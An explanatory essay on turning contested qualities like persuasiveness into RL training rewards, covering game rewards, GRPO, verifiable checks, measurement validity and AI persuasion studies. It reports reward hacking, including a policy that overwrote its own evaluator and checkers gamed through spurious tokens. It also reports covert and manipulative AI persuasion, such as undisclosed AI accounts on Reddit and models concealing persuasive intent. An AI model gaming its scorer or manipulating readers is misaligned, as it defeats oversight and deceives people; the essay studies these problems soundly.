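# Defining and measuring subjective qualities such as persuasiveness as training rewards

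## How a reward trains a model, and why games supply a clean one

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and changes slightly so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. AI companies use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to solve math problems, write software and answer questions helpfully.

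In chess, the reward comes from the rules. Many qualities people want from a language model have no such source. Whether an essay is persuasive, a joke is funny or a paragraph is well written depends on how people react, and people react differently. Such qualities are contested, meaning that competent judges can disagree about them and no agreed procedure exists to resolve the disagreement. Anyone who wants to train a model on a contested quality has to choose something to measure, collect judgements or reactions, and decide what to do when these conflict. Usually they must also build an automated substitute for the people, since training needs far more scores than people can give. Games are a useful place to start because their rules make these steps unnecessary.

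### The training loop, with AlphaZero as the clean case

Researchers call the model in training the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs. Given a chess position, a policy assigns a probability to each legal move. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by drawing one token after another. In each round of training, the policy produces some outputs, a scorer assigns them rewards, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The policy doesn't need to be shown good outputs, but it must sometimes produce one on its own, or there is nothing to reinforce. The algorithm uses only the rewards, so what the trainer meant them to measure doesn't affect the calculation.

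AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is about as clean an example as exists. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random play and gave it the rules but no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, together with a forecast of the result, v. Before every move the program runs 800 simulated continuations, leaning towards moves that the network rates highly, and from these it derives a second set of move probabilities, π. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the outcome z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the quantity

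l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term measures the gap between the forecast and the game's result. The middle term falls as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. Training on the game's result, z, which is the only judgment of quality from outside the system, improves the forecasts. Better forecasts steer the search towards better moves, and the network learns to copy those moves.

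AlphaZero could therefore play as many scored games as its computing power allowed. It trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, which took between 9 and 34 hours, and no person judged any of them. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish. Even in these games, Silver and colleagues had to choose a small part of the reward that the rules left open. They counted chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length as draws, which seems to have done no harm.

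### From scores to changes in a language model

For language models a common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sets out, each output receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

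Training makes the tokens in an output more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on each update prevents sudden large changes in these probabilities, and a penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference copy of itself.

Suppose the prompt asks for a short fundraising appeal for an animal shelter. The policy writes four drafts, and a panel of accountants marks each one 1 (persuasive) or 0 (not). The scores are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A draft that scored 1 gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and a draft that scored 0 gets −1. A panel of novelists might score the same four drafts differently.

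| Draft | Accountants' score | Advantage | Novelists' score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shelter's monthly costs | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| The story of one abandoned dog | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| A comic letter in the dog's voice | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| Figures on animals rehomed | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Every sign has flipped, so a model trained on the accountants' scores writes more about costs, while one trained on the novelists' scores writes more about dogs. Neither panel has made a mistake, and the formula cannot show that the other panel exists. Averaging the two panels' scores does not help, because every draft then scores 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, notes that the algorithm learns nothing from a group of outputs that all receive the same reward.

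Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the score differences were, which matters more for opinions than for games. Scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so a slight preference, or even noise, trains the model as hard as a strong preference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias with right-or-wrong rewards, where questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong produce larger advantages. If one output in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.9. Some later variants of GRPO drop the division.

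### What a game outcome has

The flip in the table could not happen in chess. Six properties of a game's outcome make it such a good reward, and each of them can be missing:

- The rules stay fixed, during training and afterwards.
- The game has a definite end, and the result does not change later.
- Everyone who knows the rules reads the same result off the final position.
- The setting makes no difference. Checkmate in a tournament hall is checkmate in a data centre.
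- Scoring costs almost nothing.
- A player cannot win by influencing the scorer. It may set traps for its opponent, but no move alters how the rules score the final position.

A reward can have all six and still leave weaknesses in the skill it trains. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that outplays the best humans. These attackers won more than 97% of games without playing Go well. They lured KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts could learn the method and repeat it unaided. The best-known attack works because KataGo wrongly treats a ring-shaped group of stones as safe until the attacker captures it.

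In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training games, and a new attacker beat that version 91% of the time. Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a version that lost 81% of games to another new attacker, which had used less than 5% of the defender's computing power. A Go program with a different type of neural network lost 78% of the time, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*. In that article, KataGo's creator David Wu calls such programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions it misjudges.

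The scoring was correct in every one of those games. But a clean reward confirms success only in the situations that training included. The skill can be even narrower than that. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that AlphaZero's method carried over from Go to chess but the trained networks did not, so a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

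### Mathematics and code come close

Outside games, the rewards closest to a game result are found in mathematics and programming. A program can extract the final answer from a model's output and compare it with a known solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests. A reward is called verifiable when a fixed check like these computes it. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to a 2024 training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where verifiable rewards apply: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games.

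DeepSeek's results show why verifiable rewards caught on. Its experimental model R1-Zero received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format, with no guidance on how to reason. Its average accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training ran for 10,400 steps and scored 512 outputs per step (16 for each of 32 questions), or about 5.3 million in total. At one minute each, a human reader would need about 89,000 hours to score them. A verifiable reward is therefore much like a game in how little effort each score takes. The check also stays fixed, ends with an answer and doesn't depend on who runs it or where.

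The likeness is imperfect because somebody has to write the check. Answer checkers in mathematics tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent answers. A single checker therefore gives consistent verdicts, but two checkers can disagree about the same answer. Test suites for code make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the problem its author had in mind. A model with access to its own tests can sometimes tamper with the scorer. In one experiment from the survey, the policy learned to overwrite the program that evaluated it, and did so in 99.9% of attempts while solving 1.2% of the tasks.

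Developers know that automatic checking has limits and work around them. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a system for operating computer interfaces, requires every task's checker to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference version of the finished task. A checker can pass that test and still measure the wrong thing, so a separate stage examines whether it matches the instruction. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes using exact matching where an answer has one form, test cases for code, and a trained model to judge equivalence where a correct mathematical answer can take many forms. Verifiability is a matter of degree, and much of mathematics is harder to verify than the result of a chess game.

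How much an imperfect check harms training depends on the kind of error. Random errors largely cancel out, but if the policy can trigger an error at will, it learns to do so. In one study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

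A leaky check does not always harm the model, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on the same tasks with either about three tests per task or about a hundred. With the smaller set, the main model was rewarded for many programs that the larger set rejected, and inspection showed that roughly 48% of these were truly wrong. Yet on unseen tasks it scored only 0.2 percentage points below the same model trained with the larger set. The runs were short and the models small, so the result is weak evidence about long training of a strong model, but it suggests that a leaky check can be good enough when the policy never learns to exploit the leak.

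### Persuasiveness and prose style do not

Persuasiveness lacks nearly everything on the list. No rulebook defines when someone has been persuaded, so a researcher has to pick an operational definition, a concrete measurement that stands for the quality, such as the change in a reader's agreement with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100. Persuasion has no natural end, since a reader who agrees on finishing an essay may have returned to their earlier view a month later. Readers start with different opinions and knowledge, and an argument that persuades one of them may irritate another. The same words can work in a letter from a friend and fail in a campaign leaflet. Measurement is also slow and expensive because it requires people to read the message and a comparison group who did not, since opinions shift for other reasons as well.

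The last item on the list is a problem for persuasion because the task is to influence the scorer, which a chess player cannot do to win. A sound argument, a piece of flattery and a confident falsehood may all produce the same ten-point rise in agreement, and a reward based only on that rise would score them equally. Better measurement would not solve this, because even a perfectly measured rise may come from behavior the trainer does not want.

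Prose style is in some ways easier to measure than persuasiveness, because a reader can judge a paragraph at once and a good paragraph need not change anyone's mind. But researchers can measure persuasion by what people believe or do afterwards, whereas they can measure style only by readers' judgements, which vary. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that open-ended writing has no verifier like those in mathematics, and that models trained without one tend to produce fluent but poor text. It adds that the preferences of non-expert raters (the people whose judgements supply the scores) cannot certify expert quality. Using experts instead raises the problem of which ones to choose, since experts also disagree.

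Scientific peer review gives some idea of how much judges disagree about quality. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The reviewers were specialists judging work in their own field with written instructions, so readers of short stories or political essays would probably not agree more closely.

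For mathematics and code, DeepSeek used fixed checks and avoided reward models, which predict the scores a judge would give, because it had seen models in training exploit them. It had no such check for general helpfulness, so it used reward models there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked the same exploitation. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. Other developers stage debates between models to try to get a win-or-lose result, but somebody still has to decide who won. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring by written criteria, says that programmatic checks cannot handle "the vast majority of real-world tasks".

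### The contrast in late 2026

Whether this difference in rewards shows up as a difference in ability is still disputed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where they see rapid progress, and on open-ended ones. This gap matters to them because forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research, and most tests of that assumption use tasks that are easy to check. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They therefore disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. They also disagree with people who want technology to fit existing institutions as they are,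 because they want those institutions reformed. They regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan. The team gave AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) the central research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then reviewed the results. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised unprincipled choices of data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

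Two studies from October 2026 suggest the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a new training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gains. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 follow-ups to scientific papers, and none met all the conditions the scientists had set.

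It is less clear that the missing reward explains these failures. Owen and Bye measured success as a gain in performance, which can be checked, and the agents still fell short because they didn't find the idea they needed. In Welleck's benchmark, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that nobody had done or figures that contradicted the recorded evidence. Both are factual errors that can be judged without relying on taste. "Open-ended" covers tasks that are long and ill-defined as well as tasks that have no agreed verdict, and the research studies mostly test the first kind. Narayanan has written that the agents' limits in creativity and judgement might be overcome in the near future.

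None of these studies tested persuasion or prose, where the difficulty lies in defining the reward. A short essay is not a long or ill-defined task, and a model may write one that moves many readers. But to reward it, a trainer must still decide which readers matter and what counts as moving them.

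## Deciding what "persuasive" should refer to

Social scientists have long measured ideology, democracy and other things that nobody can observe directly, and AI researchers have recently started using their methods, known as measurement theory. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduced these methods to computer scientists who were debating what makes an algorithm fair. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applied them to evaluating language models.

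### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues narrow everything people mean by a word to an explicit definition before choosing instruments, such as a question, a scale, instructions for raters and a rule for combining the answers. For persuasiveness, the definition might be the average change in agreement with a claim among British adults who read a text, compared with adults who read something unrelated. The instrument would specify the wording of the question and how to recruit readers. The definition and the instrument together make up an operational definition.

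Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often skip narrowing a concept before measuring it. They point to two widely used tests for stereotyping, in which paid online workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Asking raters "How persuasive is this text, from 1 to 5?" leaves just as much for them to decide. One may report how much the text moved them while another grades its logic, and the average of their scores then doesn't measure any single quality.

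An operational definition can fail in two ways. It lacks reliability if repeated measurements of the same thing disagree. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model, based on pupils' test results, scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. It lacks validity if it measures something other than the intended quality. American hospitals used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of these models used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients had cost less than others with the same needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. An invalid measure like this can still be reliable, since hospitals can record costs consistently.

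The difference matters because only one of these failures yields to more data. A score can be broken down as

score = true value + bias + random error

Averaging over many readers reduces random error but not bias. Jacobs and Wallach note that men on dating websites overstate their height more than women do, so averaging a thousand profiles would give a precise but wrong estimate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, makes the same distinction between random and systematic error. The arithmetic checker that accepted answers containing "python" had this kind of bias.

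There are no true persuasiveness scores to check a measure against, so researchers gather indirect evidence of its validity. They ask whether the measure agrees with other accepted measures of persuasiveness, whether it predicts the outcomes it should, and whether it avoids picking up other qualities. Persuasiveness is hard to separate from other qualities. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that it can be hard to produce texts that differ only in persuasiveness, and that asking a model for different persuasive styles changes the length of what it writes. A persuasion score may therefore partly measure length. Wallach and colleagues add that validity has to be checked again for each new use. A questionnaire that works well for comparing two campaign leaflets would need a new check before being used as a target for thousands of training steps.

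### Why the dispute over definitions lasts

Better measurement tools would not end the argument over which definition to use. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or official judges, where the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each has supporters who sincerely believe it is the true champion. Counting cannot settle the dispute because the supporters disagree about what to count. They are still arguing about the same thing, since they all admire the same earlier team and differ over which features of its play mattered most.

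Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind. People use it to credit someone with an achievement, the achievement has several parts, people can rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as success. Users of the concept know that others dispute their use of it, and they defend that use. They also trace the concept to a shared model, and their rivalry plausibly improves the activity. His real examples included art and democracy, and he conceded that none of them fits perfectly. He observed that art critics may emphasize the work itself, the audience's response, the artist's aim or the tradition. A trainer who rewards short stories by how much readers enjoy them has taken a side in that dispute, perhaps without realizing it.

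Persuasiveness fits Gallie's account less neatly because the word has two uses. Calling a speech persuasive because it won a vote is a factual claim about its effect, even if that effect is hard to measure. A judge who calls a legal brief persuasive is praising it, and means that its argument deserves to convince. Gallie's account applies mainly to the use as praise. The factual use still leaves open which readers and what kind of change should count. Jacobs and Wallach found the same confusion in arguments about fairness, where disputes that looked technical were about values. They want people to debate those values openly, because the mathematics hides them from the people the system affects.

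### Five candidates

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports that psychologists and political scientists define persuasion as communication that aims to change people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. This definition allows several measurements. For an appeal to improve conditions for farmed pigs, we could measure changes in readers' beliefs about those conditions, their attitudes towards them, or their behaviour.

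| Definition | What the trainer records | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | Readers' ratings of how convincing the appeal seems | Clarity, confidence, fit with what readers already think | Whether any reader moved |
| Argument quality | Experts' marks for evidence and reasoning | Whether the appeal deserves to convince | Whether it convinces ordinary readers |
| Immediate attitude change | Agreement straight afterwards, against a control group | A shift in stated opinion | Whether the shift survives the week |
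| Lasting attitude change | The same comparison weeks later | Opinion that withstands forgetting and counter-arguments | Whether anyone acts on it |
| Behaviour | Signatures or donations, against a control group | Influence that costs the person something | Why they acted, and changed minds that had no occasion to act |

Impressions and expert marks are practical because one reader can score one text, whereas an effect shows up only as a difference between the averages of two groups. This probably explains why impressions are so common. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of how language models persuade, says that much of the research on the models' persuasiveness concerns people's perceptions of it.

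Of the five measures, only expert marks penalise a false statistic that readers believe, though the trainer still has to choose the experts. Researchers measure lasting change least often because they have to find the same people again. A 2025 study of 76,977 people did recontact participants after a month. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used conversations with an AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that the effects persisted over time.

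If the five measures ranked texts in the same order, everyone could use the cheapest. Researchers have tested two of the links between these measures, from impressions to effects and from attitudes to behaviour.

### Seeming persuasive and being persuasive

Health campaigns have long chosen between draft messages by asking people which seems more effective, and the evidence seemed to support this. Dillard, Weber and Vail's *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes on the subject.

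The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objected that such correlations compare the wrong things. They compare people, and show that those who rate a message highly also tend to hold the attitude it recommends. A campaign needs to compare messages. The two can come apart completely, as an invented case with two adverts and three readers for each makes clear:

| Advert | Ratings | Later change in the same readers | Average rating | Average change |
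|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 |

Across the six readers, rating and change have a correlation of 0.83, yet the advert with the higher rating is the weaker one. O'Keefe suggests how this could arise in practice. Smokers who are about to quit find anti-smoking adverts convincing, while committed smokers find them stupid. Months later, a larger share of the first group has quit, even if the adverts had no effect on anybody.

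O'Keefe found little relationship between ratings and effectiveness when he compared messages instead of people. In 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was more effective 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranks on ratings and on effectiveness was −0.05. Other researchers have defended the ratings, but largely by citing correlations across people.

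This is a problem for a reward based on impressions. GRPO compares drafts written for the same prompt, so it depends on the scores to rank messages, and the ratings failed at that. The evidence comes from messages that people wrote, and a model's early drafts may differ more widely in quality, which would make them easier to rank. That advantage would fade as training removed the weak drafts, leaving competent texts to be ranked by how convincing they sound.

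### Changing minds and changing behaviour

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of the link from attitudes to behaviour in AI persuasion, a pair of experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part twice. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a real petition, using eight petitions in each experiment and ten overall, on subjects including nuclear weapons, facial recognition and mother pigs. Participants first rated their support for the petition and the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then chatted by text with a leading language model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups the model tried to get them to sign, and in the control group it discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

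Afterwards the participants rated their support again and could sign. The team counted a person as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, accepted updates from the organisation and pressed the button.

The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points over the control group, and raised donations to the sponsoring organisation by an average of £0.08. The second, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and tested eight strategies drawn from research on persuasion. Signing rose by 19.7 points, while support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

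Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five AI models, each with three kinds of persuasive instruction), the correlation between a condition's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

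Telling the model to supply facts and evidence about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signing, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments produced 20.6. A combined strategy, in which the model could draw on any of the others, did best at 23.7. Across conditions, how much participants said they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with attitude change in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second, but of about −0.15 with signing in both.

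One likely reason is that attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. Political scientists call getting existing supporters to act "mobilisation". A signature can therefore show that a conversation got someone to act, but not that it changed their mind.

The correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only 15 and eight data points. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first case and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies' effects on signing also lay within 7.5 percentage points of one another, and with about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone shifts the gap between two of them by around two points. Noise of that size would hide a moderate relationship. The experiments are still fairly strong evidence against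 a close match between the two outcomes, and the fact-based strategy's drop from near the top on one to the bottom on the other supports this.

Earlier research points the other way. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared effect sizes within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found the relative effectiveness of messages "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This is a much larger body of evidence, though it concerns variations in a message rather than conversations with an AI. The results are easier to reconcile if the match between attitudes and behaviour depends on the strategies being compared. Two versions of an argument may well rank the same on both measures. But a list of facts mainly addresses what people think, while a plan for signing tonight mainly addresses what they do, and a model can switch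 from one to the other during training.

Training on attitude change instead of signatures may be only modestly worse in practice. Every strategy increased signing substantially, including the fact-based one, so a policy trained on attitude change would probably still get people to act, though fewer than a policy trained on signatures would, and it would write differently. Signing is also a limited measure, because the team paid participants for their time and a signature takes little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects extend to harder decisions such as vaccination.

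### One forum, two measurements

Researchers have also measured AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta", so the poster decides whether they were persuaded.

For its *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on one of its models, OpenAI collected old posts and persuasive human replies from the forum and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then graded how persuasive each reply was from 1 to 5, in 3,000 evaluations. The models' replies ranked at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies. The evaluators had not written the posts and did not necessarily hold the opinions in them, so the grades reflect how persuasive the replies seemed to them.

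Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI-run accounts set up by a University of Zurich team replied to 1,061 posts on the live forum without disclosing that an AI was writing. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short report without named authors, gives results for the 478 posts that were not later deleted. Replies based on the post alone earned a delta 17% of the time, and those that also used personal details inferred from the poster's history earned one 18% of the time. The rate for human replies was 3%. Replies from a model that the team had trained on past delta-winning comments earned a delta 9% of the time. Imitating successful arguments thus worked less well than asking a model to argue, although the versions without this training also used a wider set of models.

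The Zurich report's 99th percentile for personalised replies cannot be compared with OpenAI's 80th to 90th, because the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's is the chance that a random AI reply gets a higher grade than a random human one. Zurich's is the share of forum users whose personal delta rate was lower than that of the personalised replies. Pairing random personalised replies with random human ones, and counting ties as half, would put Zurich's result at only the 58th percentile, because most replies of either kind earn no delta.

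Other differences would remain even with a shared formula. OpenAI compared its models with human replies already known to be persuasive, while Zurich used direct replies in general as its baseline. The Zurich system also wrote 16 drafts per post and posted the one that won a knockout contest judged by a language model. Most importantly, in the Zurich study, the people who held the opinions being challenged judged whether the replies were persuasive.

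A delta is still a loose measure of a changed mind. *Change My View?* (2026) separates full reversals from modified views and from mere concessions that a reply made good points. In a discussion reproduced in the Zurich report, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects gave a delta in thanks for factors they had ignored. People who post on the forum have also asked for counter-arguments, unlike most readers of a campaign leaflet.

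Language models seem to have trouble predicting which replies will earn a delta. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one had won a delta and the other had not, and asked eight models to play the original poster. The models misjudged between 41% and 46% of the replies, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Posters rewarded replies that brought in new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Human evaluators might do better, but OpenAI's system card doesn't compare their grades with actual deltas.

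The Zurich team got its more realistic measurement by experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part. The forum's moderators told members "We think this was wrong" (Live Science, *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*), and the researchers dropped the study after the backlash (The Decoder, *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*). A company that wanted to use live deltas as a training reward would have to experiment continuously on people without their consent, or tell them and accept that they might respond differently.

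### Influence that a reward should not count

Measures of effect don't record how a text influenced people. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Participants had consented to a study and learned the truth afterwards, but the signatures still measure what a model can achieve while hiding its purpose. Some strategies also relied on a kind of pressure, such as asking people to imagine regretting that they did nothing. A policy trained on those signatures would learn to ask people for escalating commitments rather than give them facts, because that worked better.

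Most people would call some of this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some say it bypasses a person's reason, others that it tricks people into a mistaken belief or an inappropriate emotion, and others that it applies pressure short of force. Each account has trouble with some cases. For example, a clever fallacy can manipulate someone while fully engaging their reason, and a guilt trip can do so without any falsehood.

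AI researchers need a way to tell rational persuasion from manipulation in a model's outputs. *A mechanism-based approach to mitigating harms from persuasive generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) counts influence as rational persuasion when it works through relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and as manipulation when it exploits biases in people's thinking or misrepresents information. A reader can often check this from the text alone, which makes the distinction suitable for a reward. But some cases are hard to classify. An accurate description of a pig in a narrow crate works through pity, which may be the right response, and a selection of true facts can mislead badly.

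In *Deception and manipulation in generative AI* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines an AI's statement as deceptive or manipulative if it leads people away from what they would believe or choose under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with the relevant information and time to reflect. This definition covers the misleading selection of facts, and it doesn't require deciding whether a model has intentions. But nobody can observe semi-ideal conditions. A trainer could approximate them by showing readers a fact-check and the best opposing case, telling them that an AI wrote the text to persuade them, and counting only the change in their views that remains. That would make each score more expensive and build the trainer's view of the relevant facts into the reward.

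How much the definition should exclude depends on what the measurement is for. OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models might be, so it needed to count deception. In one of its persuasion tests, a model played a con artist and tried to get money from another model. Someone training a model to write charity appeals needs to discourage deception, and can either build honesty into the definition of persuasiveness or measure the whole effect and subtract a penalty for forbidden methods. The penalty keeps the two judgements separate, so people can see and revise each one. Both approaches depend on detecting the forbidden methods, and text that uses an undetected one will still receive the full reward.

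## Turning people's answers into a number

After deciding what "persuasive" should mean, a trainer has to ask people a question and turn their answers into a number. The five common formats record different things, and each also captures something besides the quality itself.

| Format | What the trainer records | What else gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | One reader's mark for one text, say from 1 to 5 | The reader's habits with scales, mood, the text's length |
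| Thumbs up or down | One user's approval of one text | Who bothers to click, flattery, the speed of the reply |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two texts a reader prefers, and sometimes how strongly | Order, length, formatting |
| Opinion before and after | How far one reader moved on a scale | The wish to please the experimenter, careless answers, second thoughts |
| Randomised comparison | The gap between the average opinions of two groups | The wish to please, chance differences between the groups |

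### Ratings, thumbs and choices

Ratings give every text its own number, but people use scales differently. One reader gives a 5 to any competent text while another saves it for exceptional ones, and a reader in a bad mood may mark everything down. Scores also bunch together. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate a small language model's answers from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and a large share got a 7. Equal scores give GRPO no training signal, so ratings like these would waste much of the readers' effort.

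A thumbs-up button has only two values, so it separates texts even less finely. It costs almost nothing because people press it while using a product. But the trainer gets ratings only from people who choose to press it, and they may be reacting to something other than the text. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on collecting such judgements, notes that users can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare models, warns that slow replies may lose votes. Training on approval can also reward flattery.

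In a pairwise choice, the same reader judges both texts together, so a harsh standard or a bad mood affects both. Lambert describes training on such comparisons as common practice. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 51 practising lawyers, using legal documents that a model had written at three levels of quality. On some tasks the lawyers marked each document against a detailed list of criteria, and on others they chose between two documents. They chose the better document 66.9% of the time, whereas the marks put the better one ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for marking.

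But the better documents were also longer. Yang and colleagues therefore had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the weaker document had been rewritten so that the longer document became the shorter one. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have been right about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the marks, though length may have helped the marks too.

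Ordinary readers also tend to prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people voted between two models' answers, the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed about 127,000 votes from the French website, controlling for which model wrote each answer. An answer's odds of winning were 11% higher if it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, and 17% higher if its vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied. They could not tell whether voters were swayed by presentation or recognised better answers, since a longer answer may be more complete. Bansal and colleagues found no difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, but they had capped every answer at 128 tokens, which left little room for lengths to differ.

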